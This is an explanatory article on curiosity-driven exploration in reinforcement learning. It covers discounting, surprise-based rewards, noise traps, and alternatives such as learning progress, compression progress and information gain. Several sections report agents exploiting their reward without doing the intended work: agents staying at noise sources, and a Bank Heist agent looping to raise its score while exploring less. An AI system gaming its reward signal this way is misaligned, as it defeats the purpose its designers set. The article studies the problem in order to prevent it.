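# Curiosity traps in reinforcement learning: why agents rewarded for surprise get stuck, and whether long-horizon reward prevents it

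## Reinforcement learning and rewards for surprise

In reinforcement learning, a curiosity trap occurs when an agent rewarded for surprise keeps returning to one source of it and stops exploring. In the usual example, an agent in a maze finds a television showing random static and never leaves it. Researchers have known of the problem since 1991, but they still disagree about its cause and therefore about how to prevent it. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how such agents learn, how they weigh the future against the present, and how designers quantify surprise.

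### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or the surroundings of a physical robot. At each step, it receives an observation (a camera image, for instance) and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a number, the reward. The designer decides what earns reward but doesn't tell the agent which actions are right. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. The agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes is called its policy, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward.

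Such an agent also gathers its own training data, unlike a program that learns from examples a person has labelled. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) describes the dilemma this creates, known as the exploration–exploitation trade-off. An agent that visits only a small part of its environment learns only about that part and makes worse decisions as a result, but one that spends its time on unfamiliar places may miss reward it could have had immediately.

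### Discounting and the horizon

"More reward" needs a definition, because an action can pay now and cost later. The standard quantity is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which each one counts for less the later it comes:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the present action, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards after R₁, and one with γ near 1 gives them more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a mathematical reason for discounting: in a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite as long as the individual rewards are bounded.

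A small change in γ can greatly change how much delayed rewards count. A reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its value when γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent when γ = 0.99. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is the same total as if it had counted the next 10 or 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest, so researchers call 1/(1−γ) the agent's horizon. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) fixes a horizon of τ steps first and then sets γ = 1 − 1/τ.

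Rewards beyond the horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry only about 65 percent of the total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5 percent, the horizon is 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 at γ = 0.99.

As γ rises, an agent's choice can reverse more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can go left and receive 10 at once, or go right and receive 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 this is 4.5, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent goes right. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.5 again, because the loss counts for nearly as much as the gain before it, so the agent goes left. A longer horizon gives later rewards more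 weight, so whether it improves behaviour depends on what those rewards are.

The agent cannot calculate the return when it acts, because the rewards lie in the future. Instead, it learns a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. The return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, so after each step the agent can correct its estimate for the situation it just left, using the reward it received and its estimate for the situation it reached. Over many repetitions, the value of a distant reward spreads back to earlier situations, so a corridor that gives no reward gets a high value if it leads to the exit. The agent can use these learned values to take future rewards into account without simulating the future.

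### Sparse rewards and exploration bonuses

Value can spread backwards only from a reward the agent has reached at least once, and in many tasks the agent seldom reaches one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) mentions a maze that gives a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. Researchers call such rewards sparse.

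Suppose the exit is twenty moves away, each move offers four directions, and only one sequence leads out. An agent choosing at random finds that sequence about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. In most real mazes an agent can recover from a wrong turn, so the odds are better, but the same kind of difficulty remains. Until the first success, every reward is zero, and value estimates that began at zero stay there. If the agent learns only from the rewards it has received, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes nothing at this stage, because γ multiplies only zeros.

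Amin and colleagues take over an older division between undirected exploration, which relies on random actions, and directed exploration, which uses information about what the agent has visited little or understands poorly. Undirected exploration is simple but slow, and on a physical robot it can repeat unsafe movements. A common way to direct exploration is to pay for it. The designer adds an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, to the task reward, which comes from the environment for doing what the designer wants:

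total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

β sets how much the bonus counts. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, because the value function estimates future reward whatever its source. The agent now has something to learn from at nearly every step, long before it finds the exit.

An agent given a bonus for surprise maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that a bonus should be strong early in training and fade to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings behave. If the bonus persists, it can pull the final policy away from the optimal one.

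The formula above applies the same discount factor to task reward and to the bonus, so an agent with a long horizon for one has a long horizon for the other, whether the bonus rewards surprise or learning. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tested a bonus for learning by comparing an agent that values information for its own sake with one that plans for reward alone. Both tasks required several observations to work out which situation the agent was in. At γ = 0.9 the two agents behaved identically, because the horizon was shorter than the series of observations they needed. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. A short horizon can therefore cancel the effect of a bonus for information. This result may not hold for a bonus for surprise, which is a different quantity.

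### World models and surprise

A reward for surprise requires a prediction to compare with the outcome, and the agent's world model makes that prediction. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) was an early paper to use the term this way, for a module that learns to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Today the world model is usually a neural network that takes the current observation and the chosen action, and outputs either a single guess at the next observation or a probability for each possible one. Many agents also use the model to plan, by trying out sequences of actions on it before acting. The model's errors compound from step to step and make these plans less reliable, which gives designers a second reason to send the agent where the model predicts badly.

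*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which the world model shapes where the agent explores, and the experience gathered there changes the model. If the reward is based on surprise, the same event ordinarily earns the agent less reward each time it recurs, because the model learns to predict it. The agent should then move on to something it predicts less well.

Designers usually measure surprise in one of two ways. One is squared prediction error, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, summed over all the pixels if the outcome is an image. The other is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the outcome. This is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

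Suppose an agent presses a button that may light a lamp, with "lit" counted as 1 and "dark" as 0. If the model gives the lamp a 0.7 probability of lighting and it lights, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and −log₂ 0.7 is 0.51 bits. The table also gives the values for when the lamp stays dark, and for both outcomes under a more confident model.

| Predicted probability of light | Outcome | Squared error | −log₂ p |
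|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | lit | 0.09 | 0.51 bits |
| 0.7 | dark | 0.49 | 1.74 bits |
| 0.99 | lit | 0.0001 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.99 | dark | 0.98 | 6.64 bits |

Squared error and −log p both rise when something unexpected happens, but they differ on confident mistakes. The squared error cannot exceed 1 in this example, while −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. If a model of continuous observations, such as pixel brightness, assumes bell-curve noise of a fixed width, −log p is the squared error multiplied by one constant plus another, so the two measures rank events identically. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) accordingly treats rewards built on either measure as members of one family.

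### Noise and ignorance

An outcome can be surprising because it is random or because the agent has not yet learned about it. A fair coin flip is an example of the first, and an unopened drawer that holds either a red ball or a blue one is an example of the second. A model with no further information gives each result a probability of one half, so the first flip and the first opening of the drawer each yield −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of surprise. The model then predicts the ball correctly, and opening the drawer again yields no surprise. Every later flip of the coin still yields one bit, even if the model is perfect, so a thousand flips yield 1,000 bits in total.

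The drawer illustrates ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which Hou and colleagues define as the part of a model's uncertainty that more experience can reduce. The coin illustrates noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with infinite data. A single measurement of surprise does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

Surprise at an event often comes from both ignorance and noise. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent starts with no information about the bias. Its model first gives heads a probability of one half, so each flip produces 1 bit of surprise. As the model learns the bias, its average surprise falls to about 0.47 bits and goes no lower. The 0.53 bits that disappeared were due to ignorance, and the rest is due to noise.

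What is learnable also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, points out that a predictor's computational limits can keep its errors large even when nothing in the world is random. For a small network, a sequence that follows a complicated but exact rule may be as unlearnable as a run of coin flips.

### The first proposal and the question in dispute

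Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding prediction error, first in a 1990 technical report and then in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A controller chose the actions, and a recurrent neural network, which retains traces of earlier inputs, predicted the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. The controller's curiosity reward was proportional to the network's error. In a 2005 retrospective, he wrote that this scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. A predictor can learn what is in a drawer, but its error on coin tosses stays high however long it trains. By the end of 1991, Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead.

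Curiosity rewards nevertheless worked in several early experiments. By the same account, curious systems could improve their world models much faster than systems that explored at random, and curiosity could also help them collect task reward faster.

Interest revived when deep learning made it possible to train much larger predictors. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) again rewarded an agent for prediction error, but measured the error on learned features of the observation instead of the raw image. Bhaskara and Wang classify this as the 1991 reward in a different feature space, and argue that the agent can still get stuck on transitions no model can learn.

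There are several explanations for why an agent stays with an endless source of surprise and leaves the rest of its world unexplored. One is that the reward measures the wrong thing, since both noise and ignorance produce surprise, and that the agent should be rewarded for learning instead. Another is that the agent is too short-sighted, and that if it gave enough weight to distant task reward, exploration would be worth more than one more small surprise. A third is that the agent lacks a causal model, so it cannot distinguish disturbances it produces itself from discoveries about its world. The most pessimistic is that a sufficiently capable agent can exploit any measure of interest, so a better measure only changes where the agent gets stuck.

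## How an agent rewarded for surprise gets stuck

All four explanations start from the feedback loop between the agent's policy and its world model. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop in terms of a single quantity, the prediction error, which training the model lowers and training the policy raises.

If the model can learn everything in the world, the tug-of-war keeps the agent exploring, but randomness limits how far the model can lower its error. When the designer measures surprise as −log p, the average surprise of an event has two parts:

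average surprise = entropy of the outcome + gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones

Entropy is the average surprise that remains when a model knows the exact probabilities. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.47 bits. Jarrett and colleagues point out that training removes only the surprise above that level, so the reward converges to the entropy, not to zero. Once the model has learned all it can, only random events still produce reward, and the most random ones produce the most.

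### When noise starts to pay more than discovery

Suppose an agent can either look into a room it has never seen or flip a coin. Its squared prediction error for the room is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later visit. Its squared error for the coin stays at 0.25. This is because a model that minimises squared error settles on a prediction of 0.5, halfway between tails (0) and heads (1), so it is wrong by 0.5 on every flip.

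| Visit or flip | Reward from the room | Reward from the coin | Room, total so far | Coin, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1.9375 | 1.25 |

The room and the coin give the same reward on the third visit, and the coin gives more from the fourth visit on. The room's rewards can never add up to more than 2, and the coin's rewards reach that total after eight flips.

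Adding rooms delays the point at which the coin gives more reward, but doesn't prevent it. A hundred such rooms give a total reward of at most 200, which the coin gives in 800 flips. Even a flicker with a squared error of 0.01 gives more reward than the room from the eighth visit on. If the model learned more slowly, so that the room's error fell by a tenth at each visit instead of by half, the coin would overtake the room on the fifteenth visit.

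The coin becomes the better source of reward sooner when unseen places are farther away. Suppose an unseen room lies ten steps away, down a corridor the model already predicts perfectly. The agent earns nothing on the way and at most 2 from the room, even though the room is completely new. It would earn more by flipping the coin ten times instead, for a reward of 2.5.

The agent learns without computing these totals. Its policy shifts in small steps towards actions that brought more reward than the value function had estimated. Early in training, flipping the coin gives less reward than exploring new rooms, so the policy moves away from it. As the rooms become familiar, their reward falls below the coin's, which hasn't changed. The estimated value of situations that lead to the coin then rises, and the agent turns back towards it from further and further away. It also comes across fewer unseen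 rooms, the only things that could give more reward.

Bhaskara and Wang produced this drift in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the learnable half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the random side of the border and received its prediction error as reward. Within the first few thousand of its 35,000 steps, it had almost entirely stopped entering the learnable half.

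The curious agent's model learned practically nothing about the learnable patterns. Its final error on them was 7.11, while guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives 7.07 on the scale Bhaskara and Wang used. The model of an agent that moved at random finished at 2.35. The grid has no internal walls, which makes random wandering unusually effective, so curiosity would probably do better relative to random movement in a real maze.

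### Where repeatable surprise comes from

Randomness, or noise, is only one reason an error may persist. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard statistical decomposition that splits expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that arises when a model is unsuited to the problem, for instance because it is too simple. Variance is the error that depends on which examples the model happened to train on, and it shrinks with more experience. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it receives only the sum of all three.

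Some noise comes from sources the agent doesn't control, such as a television left on or an object that drifts at random. The agent can still choose whether to stay within sight of them. The random half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid is an example, and their agent stayed there.

Other noise appears only when the agent triggers it. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a maze with a television and an agent that holds the remote control. Each press switches at random to one of a limited number of channels. If there are eight, the agent's model can only give each channel a probability of one eighth before a press, even after the agent has seen every programme many times. Every press therefore yields −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise.

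Noise that depends on the agent's actions is harder to filter out. A common filter measures prediction error on inverse-dynamics features, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues used in their 2017 work. A network learns these features by inferring the agent's action from the images before and after it, so it tends to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. The network can ignore static on a distant screen because the static doesn't help it infer the action. But if the static appears because the agent pressed a button, it helps identify the action, so training can lead the network to keep it. Jarrett and colleagues report earlier findings that inverse-dynamics features can filter out independent noise but are liable to fail when the noise depends on actions.

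Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car moves through a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity reached 90.9 percent of them. When they added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, coverage fell to 12.8 percent. This action also froze the car, so any agent that used it had less time to explore. Part of the drop therefore comes from the task's design, although none of the six other methods tested lost as large a share of its coverage.

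A third source is detail too complex for the model to learn, which counts as bias in the decomposition. This detail may be part of the scenery, or the agent may create it. Savinov and Lillicrap observed an agent that kept firing at the walls of its maze because its model couldn't predict the marks its shots left.

Surprise can also return because the model forgets. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) identifies one cause of prediction error as training that fails to find the best predictor the network could represent. Forgetting is one way this can happen, since neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train on new data.

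Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, found catastrophic forgetting in the Atari game James Bond. Every episode opens on the same screen, so the agent's surprise at that screen should fall towards zero, but it rose throughout training. Noise can't explain the rise, because they used random network distillation, a method in which the agent predicts a fixed function of the current screen.

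To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor in a 10-by-10 grid, with an agent that moved at random and could not re-enter its starting cell until the next episode. With episodes of a fixed 200 steps, the error at the starting cell kept falling. When the episodes gradually got longer, the error rose again, because the network trained on more and more other cells between visits to the start. A game like James Bond has the same structure. The player moves in one direction and can't go back, and a better agent survives longer before it sees the opening again.

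Hwang and colleagues also measured how forgetting affects task reward. They gave an agent in a six-room maze a bonus based on visit counts, which shrinks each time the agent returns to a place, and then made the counts decay. Without decay, the agent reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When the counts lost 0.1 percent at every iteration, it earned almost no task reward. These tests show that what an agent forgets becomes surprising again and that this hurts its performance, but they don't show an agent learning to exploit its own forgetting, for example by moving back and forth between two places and forgetting each one while it is in the other.

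So the agent itself generates triggered noise and sometimes the complex detail, and forgetting happens inside its model. Researchers have observed all four sources in simulations. An agent may also create learnable surprises by building puzzles for itself, but each surprise fades as its model learns to predict it.

### Curiosity without task reward

By 2018, designers mostly used curiosity to supplement task reward, and nobody had systematically studied what it could do by itself. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with the agent on both sides, two tasks with simulated robots, and two three-dimensional mazes. The researchers recorded the game score to see how well each agent played, but the agent never received it.

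Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that an episode has ended. Normally, an agent's return stops at "game over", so an agent whose rewards are all positive loses every future reward when it dies. This alone can teach it to play. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive gets a high score without any curiosity. If the rewards are negative, the agent learns to die as fast as it can. They therefore let the return continue past death, so that dying was just another transition, from the current screen to the opening one. The agents still avoided dying, because it took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

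The reward was the world model's squared prediction error. Predicting every pixel of the next image is difficult, and small irrelevant details can dominate the error, so the study compared four ways of encoding the image for the model to predict.

| Encoding | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The model predicts the image itself | Poor in every environment |
| Random features | A network with random weights, which never change, converts the image into a shorter list of numbers | More game reward than a randomly acting agent in 70% of Atari games |
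| Inverse-dynamics features | A network learns to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it | More game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | A network learns to compress the image so that another can reconstruct it | Good but somewhat unstable |

The study's appendix gives slightly lower shares, 67 and 71 percent, for most of training. Random features did surprisingly well, and Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they stay fixed, whereas learned features change while the world model is learning to predict them. Learned features had an advantage in new surroundings. After training on the first level of Super Mario Bros., agents with either encoding carried over what they had learned to a similar-looking second level, but only those with inverse-dynamics features did so on a level with a night-time colour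 scheme.

The agents learned impressive behaviour without ever receiving a point. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant learned something like walking. In two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, the program that runs the game.

In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity could leave the agent with a lower score than random play. In ordinary Pong, the agent learned to prolong rallies rather than win them.

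### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues saw no noise trap in the games, so they built one, starting from a maze of nine rooms. The agent begins in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Unlike the agents in the games, it receives a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward, using either random or inverse-dynamics features, typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both types of features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

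In the maze, the television delayed the agents for a long time, but some got past it. This result is weaker than the thought experiment it was meant to test, in which Savinov and Lillicrap wrote that an agent with surprise-based curiosity would eventually stay in front of the television forever. Unlike a purely curious agent, the agents in the maze had a reason to leave, because an agent that stumbled on the goal received a task reward and could learn to repeat whatever led there. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have stayed permanently if surprise had been their only reward.

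Burda and colleagues concluded more generally that if an agent is itself the source of randomness, "it can reward itself without making any actual progress". They added that the same problem can arise without randomness if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too limited or the agent has an incomplete view of its surroundings.

### Why success in video games hid the problem

The games had little noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call Atari games "famously deterministic", meaning that the same actions from the same starting point produce the same result. Most of what surprises the agent in such a game is something it can learn, so rewarding surprise works nearly as well as rewarding learning.

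Game designers also put new things where they want the player to go. In Breakout, knocking out bricks scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent knows well. Curiosity and the score therefore favour the same actions. Burda and colleagues thought this alignment might be common in environments that people design, and they compared game designers to architects and gardeners, who also guide visitors through a space. Environments that nobody has arranged for a player lack this guidance.

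*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which introduces a set of test environments built on Game Boy games, reports that curiosity alone cannot clear the more complex of these games. It attributes curiosity's success on Atari to the simplicity of those environments. The paper uses curiosity to search for informative stretches of play, then extracts hints from them for another agent.

Agents get stuck again when noise is added to the same kind of game. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders one extra action, which replaced the next game image with a grid of random photographs. They trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone, using three established forms of curiosity based on raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation. Agents with each form of curiosity were vulnerable to the new action, although they could play the unmodified games.

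The same researchers found a trap that nobody had designed, in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Leaving the maze at the side of the screen and coming back moves the banks to new positions. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite, because its model couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. The new positions are effectively random to the model, although the game is deterministic and they presumably depend on something in the program that the screen doesn't show.

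The agent's score went up because banks occasionally reappeared on top of the car, which earned points without any driving. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also measured how much of the maze the car covered, and coverage fell sharply when the score began to climb. When they changed the reward to discount unpredictable events, the car explored more of the maze but scored worse. Studies of curiosity in games often used the score to judge exploration, which here would have ranked the trapped agent higher.

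## The view that learning should be rewarded instead of surprise

On this view, an agent rewarded for surprise flips a coin forever because its reward is wrong. Its learning algorithm has worked, since it found the policy that brings the most reward, and a better algorithm would only find the coin sooner. The designer used surprise as a stand-in for learning, but when experience can't reduce the surprise, the agent can keep being surprised without learning anything. An agent rewarded for learning gets no reward from a fair coin, however many times it flips the coin and however far ahead it looks.

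*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) illustrates this with two extreme cases. An agent that stays in the dark soon predicts its observations perfectly, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise never predicts them at all. Surprise is lowest in the first case and highest in the second, but neither agent learns anything, so Schmidhuber calls both boring. Data are interesting when they contain a regularity that the agent can learn but hasn't yet. This depends on the learner, so a pattern can also be boring because its rule is too complicated for a particular agent's model. The model doesn't improve, and the agent gets no reward for staying.

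### Learning progress

The simplest reward for learning compares the world model's error on an experience before and after it trains on that experience:

learning progress = error before the update − error after the update

In the earlier example, the error for a room halved with each visit, while the error for a coin stayed the same. The two rewards compare as follows.

| Visit or flip | Surprise, room | Surprise, coin | Learning progress, room | Learning progress, coin |
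|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The coin never overtakes the room, and because it pays nothing, even a distant room is worth the walk.

The formula is Bhaskara and Wang's one-step version of an idea from Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. According to Schmidhuber's later account, the 1991 system also had a second network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change in the long run, and it rewarded the agent in proportion to that expected change. Noise pushes a predictor in one direction and then back again, so it changes the predictor little in the long run, and the second network could learn this.

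The one-step version lacks that protection, because a single update can look like progress even on a fair coin. Suppose a predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. It predicts 0.5, the coin lands heads (1), and the prediction moves to 0.55. The absolute error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45, an apparent gain of 0.05. If the next flip is tails (0), the prediction moves to 0.495 and the error on that flip falls from 0.55 to 0.495. The agent can collect a reward of about 0.05 per flip forever while its prediction fluctuates around 0.5.

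The false gain arises because the formula tests the update on the same outcome that caused it. A predictor that averages all past flips avoids most of the problem, since each new flip moves the average less than the one before. Another solution is to test the update on more data.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's later proposal, compression progress, tests each update on everything the agent has observed. It relies on a link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts data well can store them in fewer bits, by giving short codes to the events it considers likely. The reward is the number of bits an improved model saves:

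compression progress = bits needed to encode the history with the old model − bits needed with the new model

The models before and after an update must encode the same history. An update that only fits the last coin flip makes the earlier flips no easier to encode, so it earns no reward. Learning Newton's law of gravity is rewarded because it shortens the record of every falling object the agent has seen.

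Compression progress can also reward discoveries that ordinary statistical learning misses. The digits of π look random to a learner that predicts each digit from the few before it, because every sequence of digits occurs about as often as it would by chance. But a short program can compute them all, and an agent that found it would need far fewer bits to store the digits. However, an agent could also create such savings artificially by scrambling data and later giving itself the key.

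Testing a model on the whole history takes time. In Schmidhuber's design, the test runs separately while the agent keeps acting, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the agent has to work out which action that was. The agent's task is also harder because the reward for a place falls as the model learns, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to perform well when rewards change in this way.

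### Information gain

Information gain measures learning by how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how its world works and gives each one a probability. After an observation, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation well. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

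information gain = Σ P(h | observation) × log₂ [P(h | observation) / P(h)]

The sum is over every hypothesis h. P(h) is the probability of h before the observation, and P(h | observation) is its probability afterwards. Schmidhuber dates the use of this quantity as a curiosity reward to 1995.

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair, so the probability of a fair coin rises from 1/2 to 1 and the gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises to 2/3 and the probability that it is fair falls to 1/3. The gain is (2/3) × log₂(4/3) + (1/3) × log₂(2/3), or about 0.08 bits.

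If the agent knows the coin is fair, it has one hypothesis with probability 1. Neither outcome can change that, so the gain is log₂(1) = 0, even though the surprise is still 1 bit on every flip.

A coin of unknown bias falls between these cases. If the agent initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, its expected gain is about 0.28 bits on the first flip, 0.06 on the tenth and 0.007 on the hundredth. For large n, the expected gain on the n-th flip is close to 0.72/n bits.

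The gain never reaches zero, because each flip sharpens the estimate a little. The total grows without limit, but very slowly. The first thousand flips yield about 4.4 bits, and the agent must then quadruple the number of flips to gain one more bit. An agent rewarded for information gain will therefore leave the coin if it can learn faster elsewhere, but it may keep flipping if it can't.

### Agents hooked on noise

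Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested this difference with a set of simulated agents that run in a web browser. They are small-scale versions of AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. Each keeps a probability for every hypothesis about its world and plans by simulating possible futures. Three of them are knowledge-seeking agents, which replace the task reward with a reward for what they observe. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define the three rewards:

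| Agent | Reward for an observation |
|---|---|
| Shannon | −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to its observations |
| Square | −p |
| Kullback–Leibler | The fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs |

The Shannon agent's reward is surprise. The Square agent's reward also rises as observations become less probable, but it has an upper limit. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is information gain, measured by how far its updated beliefs diverge from its earlier ones rather than by the fall in their entropy. A single observation can increase the entropy of an agent's beliefs, for example by making it doubt something it was sure of, but the expected fall in entropy equals the expected divergence.

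In the "Hooked on noise" experiment, Aslanides placed a noise source next to the agent's starting position in a 10-by-10 grid. The source produced random signals from a set so large that each signal was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the source and stopped exploring, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored normally.

The reason lies in how the agents calculate p. Each agent averages over its hypotheses:

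p = Σ P(h) × P(observation | h)

An observation can have a low p because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because all its hypotheses agree that the observation is random. The Shannon and Square rewards depend only on p, so they can't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the source produces one of 256 equally likely signals, and every hypothesis describes it correctly. Each signal has a probability of 1/256, so the Shannon agent gets 8 bits of reward at every step. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by P(observation | h)/p. Both numbers are 1/256, so the agent's beliefs don't change. The Kullback–Leibler agent therefore gets no reward from the source and moves on.

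The two surprise-seeking agents work well in a world without noise, as curiosity did in the Atari games. If every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty, a low p can come only from the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

Aslanides built the noise source to trap the agents. A second experiment used a more ordinary world, a grid with one dispenser that gave a task reward on 75 percent of the steps an agent spent on it. Over 200 steps, the Kullback–Leibler agent explored 98.8 percent of the reachable tiles, the Square agent 86.9 percent, and the Shannon agent 72.7 percent.

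These agents treated each tile as a separate unknown. When their hypotheses instead differed only in where the single dispenser was, the Kullback–Leibler agent's coverage fell to 77.2 percent. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The other two agents covered about 66 percent and stayed on the dispenser, the only remaining source of noise. A reward for information gain therefore encourages an agent to explore only what its hypotheses leave uncertain, so an agent that is wrongly certain about a region has no reason to check it.

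The dispenser was also the only source of task reward, so the agents stuck at it because of its noise collected a lot of reward. They outperformed an otherwise identical agent designed to maximise task reward, a result Aslanides could not explain. As in Bank Heist, a high score did not mean that the agent had explored well.

### Why learning is hard to measure

The AIXIjs agents can calculate information gain exactly because they have few hypotheses, typically between 5 and 100. Even so, the computation needed to plan for information gain grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. A neural network with millions of parameters has no list of hypotheses. Hou and colleagues note that researchers have approximated information gain with networks that represent uncertainty about their own parameters, but that these networks require a lot of computation and scale poorly to images.

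Compression progress has a similar problem. To calculate it exactly, the agent must rerun its model on the whole history after every update. Over the 35,000 steps of Bhaskara and Wang's experiment, this would take more than 600 million predictions.

One-step learning progress takes little compute to measure but is unreliable. In their half-random grid, Bhaskara and Wang found that an agent rewarded for it learned the predictable patterns far better than one rewarded for surprise, but less well than one that moved at random. They think it does poorly because it relies on a single outcome, which gives a noisy estimate of the error that will remain after training. The false progress in the coin example probably also contributes, although the network resisted noise better than we would expect from that arithmetic.

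### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues avoid measuring progress directly. Their world model has two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate of how much that observation will vary. The agent's reward is the error minus the estimated noise:

reward = squared prediction error − λ × predicted variance

λ is a weight that the designer chooses. For a fair coin, the squared error is 0.25 and so is the variance, so with λ = 1 the reward is zero. An unfamiliar but predictable room still earns a reward, because its error is high and its variance is low. This was the reward that made the car in Bank Heist explore more of its maze.

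The method depends on learning the variance before the noise has attracted the agent. If the estimate is too low, the agent still gets rewarded for noise. If the model treats errors that more training could reduce as noise, the estimate is too high and the agent neglects places it could learn about.

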